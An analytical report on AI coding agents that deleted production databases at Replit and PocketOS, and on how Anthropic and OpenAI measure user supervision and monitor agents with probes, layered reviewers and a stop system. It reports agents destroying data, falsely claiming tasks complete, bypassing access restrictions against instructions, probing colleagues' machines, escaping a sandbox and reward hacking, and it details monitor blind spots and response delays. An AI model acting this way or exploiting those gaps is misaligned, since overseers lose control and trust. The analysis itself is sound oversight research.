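Responsibility for the shared database is less clear than Masad's apology suggests. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025) that separating the development and live databases had always been possible but "required manual configuration by the developer", meaning the customer. Replit wrote in its announcement of the new system, which PulseAugur reproduces, that its apps had until then "used a single database" for both purposes. Replit marketed the service to people who could not code, who were unlikely to know that they had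 to separate anything. Replit chose the unsafe default, so it bears most of the responsibility for it.

The company made several changes over the following weeks and months, and they do different jobs.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Separate databases, with the agent unable to change production | Prevents the deletion |
| A planning mode in which the agent can only discuss changes | Prevents changes while the user stays in that mode |
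| User approval before structural changes reach production | Adds a checkpoint |
| A clearer display of which database is which | Improves visibility |
| Agent access to Replit's documentation | Makes advice about recovery more reliable |
| Better restore functions | Help recovery |

Only separating the development and production databases would reliably have stopped what happened to Lemkin, because it does not depend on the model obeying an instruction or a person noticing in time. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit launched the separation in beta in July. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read production data through a read-only copy but cannot change it. Part of the older arrangement remained until 8 June 2026, when Replit shut down the last databases shared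 between copied apps and their originals.

The agent can still affect the live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to the production database when the user publishes the app. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost, so this safeguard depends on the user reading the screen carefully.

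Planning mode is a weaker answer to Lemkin's complaint about freezes. It lets a user talk to the agent safely, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze once the user went back to building.

Visibility improved only modestly. On 1 August Replit (2025) announced that it had redesigned its display to make the two databases easier to tell apart and had given the agent access to the documentation. Either change might have spared Lemkin some confusion, but he would not have seen the deletion as it happened. SaaStr still wanted a full audit trail of what agents do and why, which it listed among the features missing from vibe-coding products in general. Recovery also improved, though it is not as simple as the "one-click restore" that Masad described. According to Replit's current instructions, a rollback does not change the database unless the user selects it, and restoring the production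 database requires a separate procedure.

### A similar deletion in April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test area that is supposed to be separate from the live system.

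The agent ran into a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, according to the summary of the founder's account in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised allowed deletions. The volume held both the production data and the recent backups. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call deleted everything.

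Crane could see more afterwards than Lemkin. His account identifies the call, the token and the volume, and gives a coherent sequence of events. But he also relies on a written confession from the agent, and The Verge advises taking the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them come from the chatbot. Railway's record of the call would be better evidence of what the agent did, though it would not show why.

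He could not have acted sooner. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation, according to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Even someone watching the trace live would have had little chance to read, understand and stop the command. PocketOS relied on a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the data from off-site copies. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours.

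PocketOS already had the kind of separation that Replit introduced after Lemkin's loss, but it failed because the agent could reach a key to the live system. Replit's spokesperson had warned customers about a related gap in 2025, saying that the company could secure the databases it supplied but that customers had to restrict access to any outside systems they connected. When a deletion takes seconds, the permissions attached to the agent's credentials matter more than how well anyone can monitor it. At PocketOS, a token without the power to delete volumes would have stopped the call, and a confirmation step at Railway that the agent could not complete alone could have stopped it too.

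## Anthropic's measurements of how people supervise agents

Lemkin and Crane each learned of a deletion after it happened, but two incidents cannot show how closely people normally watch their agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can measure this on a large scale because requests from Claude-based agents pass through its systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long agents work without stopping, how often users let them act without approval, and how often users step in.

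### Run length, approvals and interruptions

The study has two data sources, both from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is Claude Code. Because this is Anthropic's own coding agent, the company can follow a session from beginning to end. It divides each session into turns, which start when the agent begins to work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The second source is the public API, through which other companies connect their software to Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably join these requests into complete runs, so it analysed a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls.

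| Measure | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical run length (median) | Claude Code turn | About 45 seconds |
| Longest runs (99.9th percentile) | Claude Code turn | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Full automatic approval | Claude Code session | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interruptions by the user | Claude Code turn | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
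| Some human involvement | API tool call | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on highly complex ones |

Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile, so the near-doubling applies to rare runs. The figure also fell slightly after mid-January. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and infers that users were trusting the agent with more. That is plausible, but elapsed time is a rough measure of independence, because a faster model shortens a turn without giving the user any more control over it.

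Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases), and in 11 per cent it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

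Researchers outside the company have checked some of Anthropic's findings on public data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, and the longest turns lasted almost an hour, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's results. But agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, which doesn't agree with them. About 69 per cent of the data comes from Claude Code, so a different product can't explain much of the disagreement, though different users and ways of counting might. Users also objected to the agent's output in 45.7 per cent of turns without interrupting it, which suggests that most correction happens after the agent has finished.

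### Why more approval and more interruption can go together

Users who approve each command can refuse it before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt the agent, while users who have turned approval off can object only by interrupting it. Anthropic therefore interprets its figures as showing that experienced users move from checking each step to watching for trouble. It argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that laws should not require a person to approve every action.

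The figures would look much the same if experienced users were no more watchful than anyone else. A user who objects to one command in fifty would refuse it at a prompt with approval on but would have to interrupt with approval off, so the interruption rate would rise even if the user objected just as often. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting a setting.

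The heaviest users may also have differed from other users from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic's post gives only overall interruption rates, not the rate in sessions where users have switched approval off. More than half of experienced users' sessions still involved some manual approval, so the extra interruptions could come mostly from those. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In 32 per cent of cases users wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

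Logs like these can't show how many errors passed unnoticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work. In 22.6 per cent of these, the agent had misreported what it did, for example by calling an unfinished task complete. In 91 per cent of the cases where the log showed a fix, the user had to demand it. Tang and colleagues could count only the problems that users complained about, and finding out what people miss requires knowing where the errors are.

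### Approval fatigue

Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant permission prompts teach people to click yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which users "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an early Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

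A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them too. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude put to them, so they evidently do push back when they have an opinion about what they are reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, similarly found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each of their prompts set off around ten actions. Many users probably supervise the plan and leave the commands to the agent. That works badly when the plan is fine but one command is destructive, as may have happened to Lemkin.

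Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own data at risk, so people at work may do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product decision. The decline over the session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' stakes stayed the same throughout.

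Other research suggests why people click yes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval need not mean growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a system that refers every action to that reviewer can be less safe than one that refers only some. This finding comes from a calculation, not an experiment on people, but the testers' results are consistent with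 it.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each call and blocks those it rates as risky. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The new default also makes the February figures hard to update, because a user whose session runs without manual approval may not have chosen that setting.

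### Whether people notice errors

Laboratory studies can measure what the logs don't record, because the researchers plant the errors or check every result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action separately let through about 40 per cent of those that went too far. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because bad actions were frequent enough to keep them alert.

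Yan also let some participants write standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. This group let through about 60 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent asked, which was when they were least inclined to refuse. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

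Mistakes in finished work are harder to spot than a request to spend money. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

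Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers were better at catching defects, but people who often used agents were not. This does not support Anthropic's suggestion, although 36 people are too few to rule it out. Participants who caught a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62 per cent, against 43 per cent for those who missed it), probably because they were reading and thinking. Careful supervision can therefore look like inactivity in a log, so counts of clicks and interruptions are a poor measure of it.

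*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person reviewed a detailed trace. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. Groups of twelve can reveal only large effects, so the display may still have improved accuracy slightly.

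### From one session to a percentage

Anthropic produced its statistics without having staff read users' sessions. It used a tool it now calls Anthropic Insights, which *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) first described. An invented session shows how the tool works. Maya, who works at a medical clinic, asks Claude Code to fix a script that sends appointment reminders. The agent starts to edit the wrong file, and she interrupts to name the right one.

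1. The tool draws a random sample of sessions, and Maya's is among them.
2. It answers a fixed set of questions about each session, known as facets. Ordinary software counts things like the number of turns. A model reads the session to answer the others, such as why the user interrupted, and has instructions to omit private details. For Maya it might write "to say which file contains the reminder code".
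3. The tool tallies numerical and multiple-choice answers. It converts free-text answers into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that place texts with similar meanings close together, and a standard algorithm then sorts neighbouring answers into clusters.
4. It discards any cluster that has too few sessions or too few different accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
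6. Another check by a model removes summaries that still contain private information.

Maya's interruption ends up as one of 500,000 in the sample behind the line "To provide missing technical context or corrections (32%)".

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that the tool reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Judging whether a person is supervising an agent is harder than naming a topic. Anthropic's manual check of those judgements showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 87 and 67 per cent in the table are upper limits. The wording of a question can also create a false result. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will do so even when there is none. Such errors are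 hard to catch because researchers can't read the conversations behind the categories.

### What the statistics can and cannot settle

The public can learn things from aggregate data that no single trace could show, such as whether people are supervising agents less closely or using them for riskier work. In the February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls, and only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. A sharp change in either figure would give regulators reason to look more closely.

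Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used the tool to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations. The teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But the pilot excluded data from Anthropic's team, enterprise and API customers, so it would not have covered a shop's refund agent.

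None of this would help if Maya's agent deleted the clinic's appointments and she denied approving it. To resolve the dispute, an investigator would need the command, the time, the prompt shown on her screen and her response. Clio removes these details. A 97 per cent acceptance rate makes it more likely that somebody clicked yes, but it can't show that Maya did. If the failure was unusual, it might not appear in the statistics, because Clio discards small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

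Somebody would have to keep the session itself and be allowed to open it. When Anthropic uses the tool to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. Other monitors, such as the one OpenAI uses on its own coding agents, read individual sessions from the start.

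### The privacy objection

A trace that could settle Maya's case would probably contain patients' names and phone numbers, which the patients gave to the clinic, not to an AI company. It would also show when Maya works and what she gets wrong. In Anthropic's follow-up study, a model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, partly by noting whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The model could also infer the user's occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions. Anthropic reported only totals, but a clinic with the same transcripts could use the same method to rank its staff.

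Aggregation makes such exposure less likely but does not rule it out. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that they had filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract that person's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters from its pilot, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, while Anthropic considers the stronger attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. The audit is good evidence about the data Anthropic released but weaker evidence about the design, which has no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

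The objection is also about power, because Anthropic holds the records, decides who may study them and reviews the results before outsiders receive them. It also used its own figures to support a change to its product, and nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis on the same data. More detailed traces would give Anthropic more power unless outsiders also gained a right to see them.

These are good reasons to limit who can use a trace and for what purpose. Each limit also removes some evidence, as Maya's clinic would find.

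| Limit | What the clinic might do | What it costs in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Open traces to investigate errors and complaints, but never to rate staff | Warning signs that only a general search would reveal, such as a whole team approving everything |
| Role-based access | Let technicians see commands, and only a named investigator see messages and patient data | Fewer people who might spot a fault, and findings that others can't easily check |
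| Retention | Delete full traces after 90 days unless somebody has complained | Any case that comes to light later |
| Separate views | Give a patient the action, the reason and a contact, and give the public only totals | Readers must trust whoever prepared their version |

Limits on what data may be used for can also distort statistics. METR's Claude Code sample came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and they may not be typical users.

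Retention limits do the most lasting damage to evidence, because a court or an outside investigator can override a rule about who may open a file, but nobody can open a file that the clinic has deleted. Patients may take months to discover that a reminder never came. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, also set minimum periods for keeping certain logs. The clinic could reduce the conflict by deleting the conversation early and keeping a short record of each consequential action for longer, with the command, the time, the result and the name of the person who approved it. That record would show whether Maya clicked yes, but not what she had asked the agent to do or whether the prompt gave her any reason to refuse.

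## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Maya's clinic could settle its dispute only if somebody read her session, but no company has enough staff to read every session its agents produce. OpenAI has other AI models do most of this reading. It monitors the coding agents that its own employees use, so it is the developer, the operator and the users' employer. OpenAI can see its agents' actions, reasoning and internal activations, whereas Lemkin had little more than a chat window to go by. It still has to interpret all this correctly and soon enough.

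### The monitor in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It received everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including tool calls and chain of thought, and looked for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the user or the company intended. The more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

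The monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended, so it could detect problems but not prevent them. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff had deliberately provoked the agent to test the monitor. No real session reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden aims. OpenAI did find that its agents were too ready to bypass restrictions that kept them from finishing a task.

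The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported, and others that nobody had reported. Matching the employees' reports is an easy test, because employees report only what they notice.

The 99.9 per cent figure also covers only coding traffic, not everything OpenAI's agents do. In July 2026, agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on those evaluations. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. By then, however, it had used lessons from the incident to make its monitor better at catching that kind of behaviour.

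### A pause for a long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that it had suspended its employees' access to a new internal model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. By 20 July, some staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

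In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access before publishing its method. Earlier models had run into the same restrictions and given up. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

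OpenAI concluded that judging actions one at a time was no longer enough. Suppose an agent has to brief an outside contractor. It reads the staff directory, opens a salary spreadsheet to check a job title, copies the spreadsheet into a project folder, and sends the contractor a link to the folder. A rule could reasonably allow each step, yet the contractor can now see everyone's salary. To catch this, a monitor has to assess where the whole sequence is leading as well as whether each action is allowed.

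OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks a run in progress for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions.

This improves on reading sessions after they end, but it has two weaknesses. The contractor example looks harmless until the last step, so even a monitor that follows the whole run may have very little time to act. The second weakness is that the person who decides whether to resume is the one who wants the task finished. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command when prompted for approval. People may pay more attention to a monitor's warning than to a routine prompt, but probably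 only while such warnings are rare. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious and it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company gives no numbers, and it notes that a model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay.

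The label "low severity" is also debatable. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system, but the command timed out. Neither case did much harm, partly through luck. A monitor meant to catch an agent before it does damage should probably be graded on what the agent attempted.

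### Five layers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring again after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system that first checks everything using little computing power, then uses more on whatever looks suspicious. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers, numbered from zero, followed by a human response.

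| Layer | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activations at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates | Suspicious activity, plus a random 5% sample of unflagged activity |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | Text: the agent's tool calls and whatever reasoning is available | Cases that still look concerning |
| 2. Investigative agent | The case in more depth, including the sequence of events | Cases that need further investigation |
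| 3. Automated investigation | The same kinds of evidence, with more computing power | Alerts for people |
| Human response | The alert and the activity behind it | A decision to dismiss the alert or pause the activity |

The automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

Probes suit the bottom layer because they work on numbers the model has to compute anyway. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used probes to look for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating, and probes efficient enough to detect it in real time. Probes also do not rely on what the model writes about itself, which matters more now that OpenAI has found the reasoning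 of its newer GPT-6 Astra model harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

But a probe produces only a score. An engineer who learns that a session scored 0.93 for "suspicious" can't tell from that what the agent did. The later layers have to connect the score to particular commands and events before anyone can judge the session.

A false alarm also does less harm if the case is passed to another layer than if it is blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes filters for conversations with AI models, explains that if the first filter refused everything it flagged, each false alarm would deny a user an answer. If it only sends flagged exchanges to a better filter, a false alarm leads to a second check, so the first filter can use less computation and flag more. One such design was about as robust as a single large filter and needed 5.4 times less extra computation.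 That figure may not apply to OpenAI's monitoring, which is a different task. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covered.

If the probes don't flag a session, the better monitors above them check it only if it is in the random sample. Any session the probes miss therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a second check. That is too low to protect against a particular incident, but the sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes are missing.

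### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI tested its monitoring system on recordings of past incidents and reports that it flagged 79.6 per cent of them as urgent, 90.3 per cent for security review and 91.4 per cent for misalignment review. The urgent rate matters most for an incident still in progress, because even a correct flag may come too late if it waits in a queue until the next morning.

The result depended heavily on which model did the monitoring. Three models scored 20.4, 63.4 and 79.6 per cent. The weakest would have left about four incidents in five without an urgent flag, even though it had a record to read.

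This spread bears on an old worry about using AI to monitor AI. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, or a close relative, the two may have the same blind spots, and a scheming model might not report itself. An older or unrelated model would be more independent, but it may understand the sessions less well. OpenAI mainly uses its most powerful models and has several monitors, including older ones, read each session. That seems a sensible compromise, because the misbehaviour OpenAI mostly sees is an excessive drive to finish the task, and there is little sign of agents covering for each other. It would be a weaker defence if agents began to do so.

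All five percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 93, and no smaller set of recordings would produce them. If the set contained 93 incidents, 90.3 and 91.4 per cent differ by one case, and the 79.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The gaps between the three models are far too large to be due to chance.

A larger set would not solve the main problem, which is that it would include only incidents somebody found. Suppose OpenAI's agents caused 120 incidents, and its staff and monitors found 93. Testing a monitor on those 93 shows how well it recognises them, but the 27 that nobody found are probably harder to recognise. A monitor that scored 80 per cent on the test could catch 80 per cent of all incidents, or 65 per cent, or fewer. OpenAI may also have used some of the same incidents to improve the monitor, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in,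 which would raise the score without making the monitor better at catching something new.

OpenAI also looks for missed cases by testing the system on simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic and having people try to defeat the monitors. Testers know a simulated attack is there even if no monitor flags it, but they can simulate only what they have thought of. An audit of real traffic can find misbehaviour that nobody thought to simulate, but only if the auditor recognises it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of several methods, each with its own blind spots.

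### Why most flags can be false

Even a monitor that catches most misbehaviour can produce mainly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions, of which one in 10,000 is bad. The monitor catches 80 per cent of the bad sessions and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, although the 80 per cent is close to OpenAI's result for urgent flags.

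| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 10,799 flags, or about 7 per cent, are correct. The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand, but there are almost 10 million harmless sessions. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work.

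Catching every bad session would raise the share of flags that are real only to about 9 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 0.01 per cent of harmless sessions would raise it to 44 per cent. A company that wants people to take its alerts seriously therefore has to focus mostly on reducing false alarms, but a test on recorded incidents measures only how many bad sessions the monitor catches.

OpenAI's alerts in March were much rarer than in this example. About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions is at most one in 10,000, compared with about one in 900 here. It's impossible to tell from the number of alerts alone whether OpenAI's monitor was very precise or raised an alert only when the evidence was strong, in which case it probably missed more cases.

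Layering monitors reduces false alarms. Suppose a second monitor reads the 10,799 flagged sessions, keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the harmless ones. People would receive 720 real cases and about 500 false alarms, so 59 per cent of the alerts would be real. The second monitor would miss 80 real cases, on top of the 200 that the first overlooked. These results also depend on the second monitor being able to tell apart sessions that the first rated equally suspicious, which is less likely if the two are similar models.

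A random 5 per cent sample of the unflagged sessions would contain about half a million sessions and, on average, ten of the 200 bad ones. A reviewer who found all ten could multiply by 20 and estimate that the first monitor had missed 200 in total. The estimate would be rough, because the sample could by chance contain six or fourteen bad sessions. The second monitor, with its 5 per cent error rate, would also wrongly flag about 25,000 sessions in the sample, making the ten bad ones hard to find. Checking a random sample therefore requires a much more precise method than checking only suspicious cases.

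### Alert fatigue

People who respond to many false alarms tend to take later alarms less seriously, which is called alert fatigue. It is similar to the approval fatigue of Claude Code's users, but it affects the staff who are supposed to catch what users miss. In the example without a second monitor, a responder who opened a hundred flags would find about seven real ones. After a few weeks, the responder could reasonably guess that any single flag was a false alarm, but making that guess every time would miss about 800 real ones.

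False alarms are a problem in practice too. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises research in which AI models reading agents' logs caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking but raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. About two flags in five were therefore real, a much higher share than in the example, but the share would be lower in logs where reward hacking was rarer.

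People could hardly read everything instead. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, the evaluation group that took part in Anthropic's pilot, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse its evidence. The investigators still had doubts about whether the models' output was truthful.

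When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends an urgent call to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This is a good rule for a tired responder, because uncertainty leads to a pause by default. But it also raises the cost of unresolved false alarms, since they can interrupt an expensive training run. That will put pressure on the company to raise the threshold for urgent alerts, or on responders to call alarms false too quickly, and either would make the system look more accurate.

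### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something concerning. Responders then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the first detection even if both targets are met.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run reached the public internet from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and began questioning an outside chatbot. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's incident report.

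| Time since the agent's first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring system raised an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledged it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stopped the run by hand |

Detection worked fairly well, and a person responded almost at once. But the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and the agent kept going for about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the urgent alerts covered by the August rule, staff should have paused the run within about half an hour unless they had shown that the alarm was false. OpenAI afterwards paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training this model.

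OpenAI has since introduced a faster way to stop a run. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs using models across OpenAI's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room works because an agent has to go back to its model for every new step. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

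1. A monitoring system decides that a job should stop and sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as ended.
2. The job sends its next request to the model.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, finds that it does not, and refuses the request.

The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which takes time to update. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

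If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore lose access to its own model. An ordinary fault could also halt much of OpenAI's research, which gives the company a strong reason to keep the system reliable and perhaps some temptation to create exceptions. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Models that serve customers run on separate systems with their own emergency procedures.

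If staff had used Control Room as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have stopped about 16 minutes after its first query. That would have been a large gain, but the 35 seconds Control Room takes to stop an agent start only when a person or an automated monitor decides to intervene. It does not shorten the 12 minutes before the alert, and it can't make a hesitant responder decide. It works by refusing the agent's further requests, which doesn't undo what the agent has done or necessarily end a program it has already started. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so even a 35-second stop would have been too slow.

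### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about this system comes from OpenAI. Its own staff receive the alerts, and the research team that gets an urgent call may want the run to continue. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In September it also began publishing reports on misaligned behaviour, starting with six, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The reports cover cases that OpenAI has found and chosen to describe.

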